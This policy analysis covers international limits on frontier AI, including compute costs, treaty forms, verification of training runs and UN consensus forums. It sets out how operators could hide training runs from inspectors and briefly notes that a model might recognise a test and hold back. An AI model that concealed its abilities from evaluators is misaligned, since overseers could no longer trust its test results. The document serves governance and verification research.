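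They would start a long way behind. According to the blueprint, American clusters in October 2025 had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. The EU plans five very large data centres by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. If they all open on time, Europe will have several times as much computing power as in 2025, but American companies are expanding too. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, expect a substantial gap until at least 2030. Both contributed to the blueprint, so they have no reason to exaggerate the problem.

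The projected costs are high but not impossible for a group:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The blueprint extrapolates these figures from past trends, in which the cost of the leading training run grew about 2.4 times a year and the cost of the leading cluster 1.9 times. It warns that this method has serious limitations. The figures for training runs exclude salaries, and the true costs may be higher. Amodei had expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A developer also goes through many experiments and failed attempts for each successful model, so one cluster would not keep the partnership at the frontier for long.

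Countries other than the United States and China may find researchers easier to get than chips. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, the field behind today's AI, 87 come from or work in one of these countries. But that number includes long-settled emigrants, such as a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and they would need a very good reason to move home.

Hardware is the weakest part of the plan. The partnership would still have to buy American chips, and the American government could refuse to license them, as it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Washington restored access on 1 July, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report, but a partnership could not plan a five-year programme around such decisions. Training one model across data centres in several countries would make better use of Europe's scattered chips, but nobody has yet shown that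 the newest distributed training methods work at the scale of the largest frontier models.

### Would it help a limit?

Nicolas Miailhe, who helped write the blueprint, thinks pooling resources would help countries hold developers to account. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, he argues that a joint programme would give middle powers leverage, make them better at evaluating models and strengthen their claim to take part in verification. He has a point about evaluation, because people who have trained a large model know how developers could hide a training run or make a test result look better than it was.

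But a partnership that developed frontier AI might also join the race. Its members would face pressure to justify tens of billions in public money, and the easiest way would be to build a better model than the Americans. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not put safety first "by default". Any later limit would also need the partnership's agreement. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union demanded that talks on medium-range missiles in Europe take account of British and French nuclear forces, which made a deal with the United States harder to reach.

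The members could deal with much of this in the founding agreement by promising to stay below any ceiling that the United States and China both accepted, and by letting outside evaluators watch every training run from the first day. The partnership would then have something to offer the two powers, since the members would be giving up a model they could build. A ceiling would also help the partnership catch up, because the frontier would have stopped moving and reaching it would cost less each year.

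If middle powers want a limit, though, they have a cheaper option than a complete frontier programme. A shared institute with a few thousand advanced chips could run difficult safety tests and study inspection methods without trying to overtake anyone. The main reason to build a complete programme is as insurance, in case the powers never agree and access to AI is used to coerce other countries. That may be worth the money, but it would probably do more for the members' independence than for limiting frontier AI.

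### Two countries, a club or everyone

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests is an example of an agreement that a few powers made and others joined later. More than a hundred countries eventually signed it. France and China, which were developing their own weapons, refused. China called the treaty a fraud and tested its first bomb in October 1964. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still ended most atmospheric testing, because the three original members had been doing most of it.

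The attempt at a universal ban has gone more slowly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although no country except North Korea has carried out a test explosion since 1998.

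An AI agreement could take any of three forms. One is a club agreement, which would include the two powers, the main chip suppliers and the countries that host large data centres, perhaps fifteen or twenty members in all. Others could join later.

| Form | Speed | Coverage | Acceptance by those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers | Possibly months, once both want it | Nearly all frontier developers now, but fewer each year | Poor, especially if the two also control chip sales |
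| Club agreement | Probably one to three years | Also covers chip supply, rented computing power and some likely newcomers | Better if any country can join on published terms |
| Universal treaty | Probably many years | Potentially every country, but only those that ratify | Best, because no country is left out against its will |

Even the two-power option could be slower than it looks. Trump could make a political commitment without Congress, but his successor could drop it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Some Democrats want stricter rules on AI, but few would want to give Trump a success, and many distrust China.

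Taiwan is a problem for every form of agreement. It makes more of the essential chips than any of the negotiating countries, but China claims it as its territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Taiwan could still apply the agreement's export rules through its own law, just as it already follows many international export controls without belonging to the groups that write them.

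A club agreement looks the most promising for a lasting limit, but it need not include every member from the start. The two powers could begin with a short pause, since nobody else could overtake them in a year, and use that time to bring in suppliers and host countries. Developing countries would need something in return for joining. China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, richer members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay to comply, and both countries joined within about two years. The equivalent for AI would be guaranteed access to approved models and funded help with testing, offered while most developing countries are still far below the limit.

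## Could compliance be checked across rival powers?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to slow down just because the other promises to. To check a pacing agreement, inspectors would need to know about large training runs, the chips and electricity they use, and the abilities of the finished models. Chips are easy to count once found, but it is harder to tell what they are computing, and harder still to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

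### Estimating a training run

Anyone who knows four numbers can estimate the compute in a training run:

Training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%:

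100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Inspectors could count the chips, look up their speed and use electricity records to work out when the chips were running. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that is actually used, is the hardest number to check because it depends on the company's software. A company that declared 40% and reached 60% would do 50% more training than it declared. The agreement would also have to specify the precision of the calculations, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

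*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four cap the computation used in a training run, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A low limit leaves a wider safety margin but is much harder to police. A thousand chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, while reaching 10^27 would take 100,000 chips more than nine months.

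### How a cheat could hide one

A company could make the run in the example less visible by using fewer chips for longer. Using 25,000 chips for a year would provide the same amount of training but reduce power demand from about 100 megawatts (MW) to 25 MW. A limit on cluster size would miss this, so the agreement would have to limit total FLOP.

The company could also split the run among several cloud providers and keep each part below the level that providers must report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs. The parts of a split run must exchange results, which used to require very fast connections. But startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the sites in one such run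 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody knows whether these methods can scale with them.

A third trick is to train a powerful model above the limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the limit. Inspectors who looked only at the smaller model's training would find nothing wrong, so they would have to count every run that contributed to that model.

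Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit even if nobody cheats. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 900 days to complete the run in the example. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the same cluster starting two years from now could match that performance with one-eighth of the compute, in about 113 days. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each time.

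### Registering chips

A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from the factory onwards, which would reveal chips that went missing on the way to a declared data centre. Ansari thinks this needs some engineering but no new science. New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few companies make them.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Nobody could hide a million chips in one place, but 100,000 would be enough for the run in the example if they were as fast as H100s.

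Software can check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The register of chip locations would be a valuable secret, because it would show a rival where a country keeps its computing power and therefore what to attack in a war.

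### Satellites and electricity records

Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find them reliable down to about 10 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100 chips, because a site that size needs cooling towers that are unusual on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but governments can also disguise sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

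Electricity records help identify a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so an inspector would need other evidence.

Satellites mostly show what governments already expect rivals to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START let each side monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Electricity records would reveal more, including how busy a country's factories are, and inspectors could get them only with that country's help.

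Some researchers are more hopeful about finding secret projects. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal called Plan A for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects. But the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, twice as many as in the example. Under a ceiling, the declared projects would also have stopped, so a covert project could take years and still be the first to pass the limit.

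### Inspecting data centres

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now, though it takes a lot of staff. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their numbers with the register and check how the machines are connected, but they could not tell by looking whether a chip was training a model. A visit would also show a rival how the company arranges and protects its machines, and might let a spy plant a device or copy a model.

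*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this kind of access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. At the extreme, a government would turn its AI chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the same chips also serve paying customers. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) concludes that a training pause agreed today would probably require such a shutdown. A pause enforced this way would also take AI away from the hospitals and banks that use it.

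### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement would cost companies less if it let them keep serving customers and limited only the work that makes models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts this work from 66% of its compute to 20%. Companies would log every job and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic system could not withstand determined cheating, but they think more auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a million chips could still misreport how it used 60,000 of them.

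Sensors could provide a check on the logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a GPU. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals that contained training, even when Kimpson used five different methods to disguise it. When training alternated with permitted work, the software detected all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds.

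The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine many readings before alerting an inspector. A more serious weakness is that if an operator secretly trained a model while the software was learning what permitted work looked like, the monitor might miss later training without showing any sign of a fault.

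*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining sensors with reruns. A company would save snapshots of its model during training, and inspectors would rerun a few stretches of the training on computers that both sides had secured, to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. Power meters would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the chips' work.

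The reruns would need the company's model and data, its most valuable secrets, and building computers that both sides trust with them is still an open problem. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which reruns work on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to avoid part of the problem by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would get raw evidence, but they would still have to work out whether the company had complied.

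The most precise method would be a secure counter inside each chip. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the figures. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get enough into data centres. Even if work began now, secure counters would not be widespread before 2032. China would also have to believe that an American counter was not sending Chinese secrets to Washington. Some designs would let a foreign authority turn the chip off, and few importing countries would accept that.

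### Testing finished models

Evaluators can already run many of the tests that a capability threshold would require, as long as the developer cooperates, but the results are less conclusive than those of nuclear inspections.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI evaluation with checks under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained physicist could verify the reading. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI model. A test can show that a model is able to help design a dangerous virus, but a model that fails the test may still have that ability, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have recognised the test and held back.

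Taylor warns in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models are improving faster than people's ability to check them. Taylor, who established the US government's AI testing centre, wants public, standard tests. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set their own thresholds for extra caution, with no common benchmark. Any country could repeat a public test, but developers could train their models to pass it, so evaluators would have to keep some questions secret.

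Testing a model can expose information that is dangerous in itself. An evaluator who removes the model's safeguards may learn how to make a weapon, and the United States would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors an American model without safeguards.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one a company is using. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that can prove which model produced a reply without revealing the model's parameters. The prototype, by Anthropic and several partners, uses about 72 times as much GPU capacity as producing an ordinary reply. If inspectors asked for proof of one reply in a thousand, chosen after the company had sent all the replies, the proofs would add only about 7% to total GPU use. Such proofs would not reveal a stronger model that a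 company had kept to itself, but Anthropic says they could help verify pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

### Whistleblowers

Employees could report almost any kind of violation, including those that sensors miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simpler and closer to ready than the hardware, but are unsure how well the programmes would work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that AI research needs relatively few chips, so a banned experiment might be discovered only if someone disclosed it.

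Someone is much more likely to report a large secret project than a small one. If each person had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 98% for a team of 200 but only 33% for a team of 20. A government running a secret project would also choose loyal people and watch them closely, which would probably lower the chance of a report.

An engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors could face prosecution for espionage in China, and possibly in the United States if the project was classified. A treaty would have to make such reports legal in every member country. It should also limit the reports to evidence of a violation, so that informants do not hand over unrelated trade secrets.

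### Who would appoint the inspectors

The independence of verifiers is already a problem within the United States. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of computing credits used in METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign government might reasonably hesitate to rely on the findings, even though the funding does not make them wrong. California lawmakers have passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

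Rivals would also have to let each other's inspectors in. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government had based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a scientific calculation, and neither wanted to give the other's spies too many opportunities.

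Daley describes how an American–Chinese system might work. Companies would have to declare large training runs in advance and keep records that would reveal any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare the records with chip inventories and request a visit if something looked wrong. The hosts could cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. Daley warns that better analysis might not make agreement easier, because AI that helps a secretariat find violations can also extract more secrets from the same records.

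Governments should be able to inspect each other's sites without first making an accusation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site since 1997, but none did in the first 25 years. New START let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other. A similar allowance for data centres would make visits routine and let each government choose its own inspectors, as long as the other could reject known spies.

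### Findings that other countries could trust

An inspection system that satisfied Washington and Beijing might still leave other governments unable to judge its findings. In February 2003 the United States showed the Security Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The intelligence turned out to be wrong, but most members had no way to check it. They would be in the same position if one power accused the other of an illegal training run.

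Developing countries could judge compliance for themselves more easily if they had the raw data. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty collects signals from more than 300 stations and shares them with its members, so a seismologist in Nairobi can examine a suspicious tremor without relying on an American or Chinese report. An AI secretariat could share satellite images and test results in the same way, though it would have to withhold companies' secrets.

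Joint regional evaluation centres would give smaller countries people who could use this information. The Caribbean states might run one centre and several East African states another. Their staff could repeat safety tests, add tests in local languages and spend time working at the secretariat. They could also check FlashProve's proofs without expensive chips, since one check takes about 21 seconds on a single thread of an ordinary processor. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals, have run a joint nuclear agency since 1991. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, which has helped the two countries trust each other without relying entirely on outsiders for inspections.

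Regional centres would depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and they could not find hidden computing clusters by themselves. They would also need secure funding to be able to publish results their host governments or donors disliked. If centres in two regions tested the same model separately and got the same result, that result would be hard to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda.

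### What could be checked now

| Commitment | Could rivals check it now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a model off the market | Yes | The company could still use it in-house |
| Turn off the chips in declared data centres | Yes, if inspectors can enter | Hidden sites |
| Declare every data centre above 10 MW | Mostly | Deliberate concealment |
| Stop large training runs but keep serving customers | Not reliably | Sensors and reruns that work at full scale |
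| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Not reliably | Trustworthy logs of in-house use |
| Keep every model below a capability threshold | Only in part | Secret models, and abilities that tests miss |
| Ban a line of research | No | Research needs few chips |

A check can be useful without catching every violation, because in the assurance game between the two powers, pacing became the better choice once a government thought its rival was more than one-third likely to pace. Inspectors also have time at first, since a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost two and a half years to complete the run in the example. Satellites and inspections of idle chips might be enough for a pause of a few months. A limit lasting several years, with AI services still running, would need equipment that engineers have so far tested only on a small scale.

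The two governments could begin to close that gap without slowing AI development. Each could install its sensors on a few hundred of the other's chips, in a building with no commercial models or data, and the other could then try to hide a training run from those sensors.

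## Can consensus forums produce a limit?

Most international forums that discuss AI work by consensus, so a government that would lose from a limit can usually keep it out of the text. Since 2023 these forums have produced several declarations, a scientific panel and a new UN meeting, but they have not limited what anyone may train. Some people blame the lack of a limit on the number of countries involved, while others blame the most powerful countries for refusing to accept one.

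### How one objector changes a text

Because a single objection prevents consensus, governments usually offer to weaken a text before anyone has to block it. In December 2015 almost 200 parties were about to adopt the Paris climate agreement when American lawyers noticed a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. That word would have created a legal duty, and President Obama might then have had to submit the agreement to a hostile Senate. The organisers changed it to "should" and called the change a correction, and the parties adopted the agreement that evening.

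The General Assembly can outvote an objector. In September 2024 Russia tried at the last minute to amend the Pact for the Future and its digital annex, the Global Digital Compact. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, and the text stayed as it was. But Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a government that loses the vote can carry on as before.

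A binding Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In April 2024 thirteen members supported an American and Japanese text against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but Russia vetoed it. The threat of a veto also changes wording. In March 2024 negotiators replaced "permanent" with "lasting" in a resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza, and the United States abstained, allowing it to pass.

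A treaty binds only the states that join it, and negotiators may weaken it to attract a reluctant power. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. During the talks, the United States and several other countries pressed for lighter duties on private companies. The final text applies to public bodies, but each country that joins can choose how to deal with companies. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

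None of these procedures can impose a training limit on the United States or China against its will. The procedures differ mainly in how much other governments can do without those two countries.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The best-known AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, joined the EU in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the danger together but accepted no limit on the models.

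In Seoul six months later, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. A larger group of ministers signed the statement on severe risks and hoped to propose thresholds before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

France held that summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit instead of the AI Safety Summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The final declaration contained no thresholds, and more on access, jobs and energy than on severe risks. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue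 on AI Governance Reveals* points out that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. They did so at the UN that September.

The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which included a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and a list of voluntary projects. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI there, so endorsing the text evidently required Washington to give up very little. Guterres spoke mainly about who would benefit from AI, and Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) reports his warning that a few rich countries or billionaires could not decide its future.

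| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable refusals | Language on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Severe risks, with thresholds to follow |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations | United States, Britain | Safe and trustworthy AI, without thresholds |
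| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | None among the leading AI powers | Secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary work |

The safety language faded as the number of signatories tripled. Wider participation may have weakened it, but the hosts also changed. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted AI to help development. The United States also changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. Even the 28 countries at Bletchley only described a danger and set no limit, so the later summits had none to weaken.

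### What the UN has built

The UN's case for including everyone is based on a count by its advisory body on AI in 2024. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) reports that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI initiatives of recent years and only seven belonged to all of them. Those seven were the G7 members, and no other country could have belonged to all the initiatives because one was a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is therefore much better evidence of exclusion than the figure of seven.

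In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not stop the appointments, but the Assembly had asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can therefore warn governments about frontier models but has no mandate to tell them where to set a limit.

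The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres drew warnings from it about AI's speed, the concentration of power and the difficulty of knowing what is true. Participants at a July meeting described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) thought the report had taken the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The report came 22 months after governments agreed to create the panel, a long time in frontier AI.

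The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the same day. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries, and Guterres spoke of 193, the UN's full membership. The co-chairs' count is probably the most reliable, and it is high for a first meeting.

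Guterres's claim that 111 of these countries were new to any discussion of AI cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and every UN member could join the talks on the Digital Compact. Neither Berliner Zeitung nor UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* gives a source for the figure. He may have meant the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives. If 163 of the UN's 193 members came to Geneva, only 30 stayed away, so between 88 and 118 of those countries attended. His figure of 111 falls within that range, although some of those countries had since endorsed the texts in Paris or New Delhi.

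Including so many governments did change the agenda. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that defends free expression and privacy, complains in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the organisers assumed more access to AI was always desirable and neglected who profits from it.

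In his opening speech, published as UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared ways to evaluate and verify risks. He also asked for strict protection of children. The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

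1. AI offers large benefits, but countries must weigh them against the risks and build real capacity.
2. Gaps in computing, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring people together.

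The list included the protection of children but not baselines for frontier systems. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, which meant that no single government could hold it up, but also that it commits nobody to anything.

### The test case of autonomous weapons

The best recent test of a consensus rule comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed precisely enough to spare civilians. Any of its 128 members can block a decision.

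A large majority wanted binding rules when the members met in Geneva in November 2026. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had already settled what an agreement might contain but not whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution in favour of negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, led by Brazil, Austria and others, proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument, and that about 100 supported binding rules fairly soon.

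Russia first objected to observers, including the EU, and its objection kept delegates out of formal sessions for much of the week. They continued informally and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that governments agreed on two years of "elaboration" of an instrument, because some had rejected the word "negotiation", and left out any reference to a legally binding one. The experts will report in 2028 and may still recommend binding rules.

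Like Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding commitments, and two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye had resisted them as well. "Some people are hiding behind Russia," a Brazilian diplomat said. Consensus makes hiding easy because there is no vote to record who objected. Britain and Türkiye want an international agreement on AI, so if the EU diplomats are right, a government can support rules for AI in general and still resist binding rules on its own weapons.

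Notizie.it reports that some supporters, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, also softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

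The same convention has produced a ban. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States had been developing such weapons but dropped its opposition a few weeks earlier. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol. It was adopted under the same consensus rule, but this time the major powers were willing to give up the weapon.

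When the powers refuse, the other countries can leave the forum and write their own treaty. Canada led such an effort after the convention's members agreed to only modest restrictions on landmines in 1996. The next year 122 countries signed a complete ban, without the United States, Russia or China. The ban greatly reduced the trade in mines and cleared large areas of land. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

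This approach would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Countries that signed the landmine treaty could destroy their own mines, which did some good even if Russia kept its stock. A treaty among countries without frontier companies would have almost no training runs to stop.

### Too many countries or too few willing powers?

Under consensus, each extra country adds another possible objection. Suppose that each of 126 ordinary countries has a 1% chance of blocking a proposed limit, and each of the two AI powers has an 80% chance. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody blocks it is 0.2² × 0.99^126, or about 1%. The table shows how this changes if the powers negotiate alone or become more willing to accept a limit.

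| Chance that each power blocks the limit | Two powers alone | Two powers and 126 others |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 81% | 23% |

If the powers mostly oppose the limit, excluding all other countries raises the chance of agreement only from 1% to 4%. Persuading the powers raises it to 23%, even with all the other countries present. These numbers are invented, and real countries often object in groups, but the example shows why both explanations are partly true. A large membership becomes a serious obstacle once the powers are willing, and before then excluding the other countries helps very little.

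The record looks most like the top row. The United States and China have held talks without other countries and have announced no limit. The United States is also willing to sign texts with many other governments when it agrees with the contents. Brookings reports that in June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement in Washington on the opportunities of AI. China's new organisation in Shanghai has a similar number of members and has not limited training either.

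Wide participation has probably made it harder to keep attention on frontier safety, as the submissions to the Global Dialogue suggest. Having too many forums can also cause problems. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that overlapping institutions let governments and companies choose whichever suits them best, while African states negotiate individually with much stronger blocs. If those states coordinated their positions first, a large meeting would have fewer separate demands to reconcile.

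Leaving countries out can also make a limit hard to enforce. In the 1970s some whaling companies avoided international quotas by registering their ships in countries outside the International Whaling Commission. AI companies could similarly avoid a limit by renting chips abroad. Governments have not yet agreed on an AI limit, so there is no evidence of how serious this problem would be for AI. The most damaging absences so far have been those of the powers themselves, such as China's at Seoul and America's at Paris.

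So far, the refusal of the most powerful states explains the lack of a limit much better than the number of countries does. Nobody yet knows whether Pakistan or Nigeria would block a limit that both powers wanted, because no government has proposed one to them. It is also clearer how to get around a small objector than a powerful one. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. More than 100 countries have since joined, but the vote could not bring in the two largest arms exporters of the time. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but later announced that it would not ratify.

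The UN can still do useful work while the powers refuse a limit. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", so that countries could share safety work and bargain together. The proposal would not reduce the technological dominance of the United States and China. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, described the same limitation in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), saying that the brakes belong to a handful of companies and the governments that host them.

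### The decisions due in 2027

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The scientific panel will have a new annual report ready. Brookings reports that the panel has a three-year mandate but that the Assembly has authorised only this one further dialogue. Governments will therefore have to decide whether to continue the dialogues and whether to use them for more than exchanging views.

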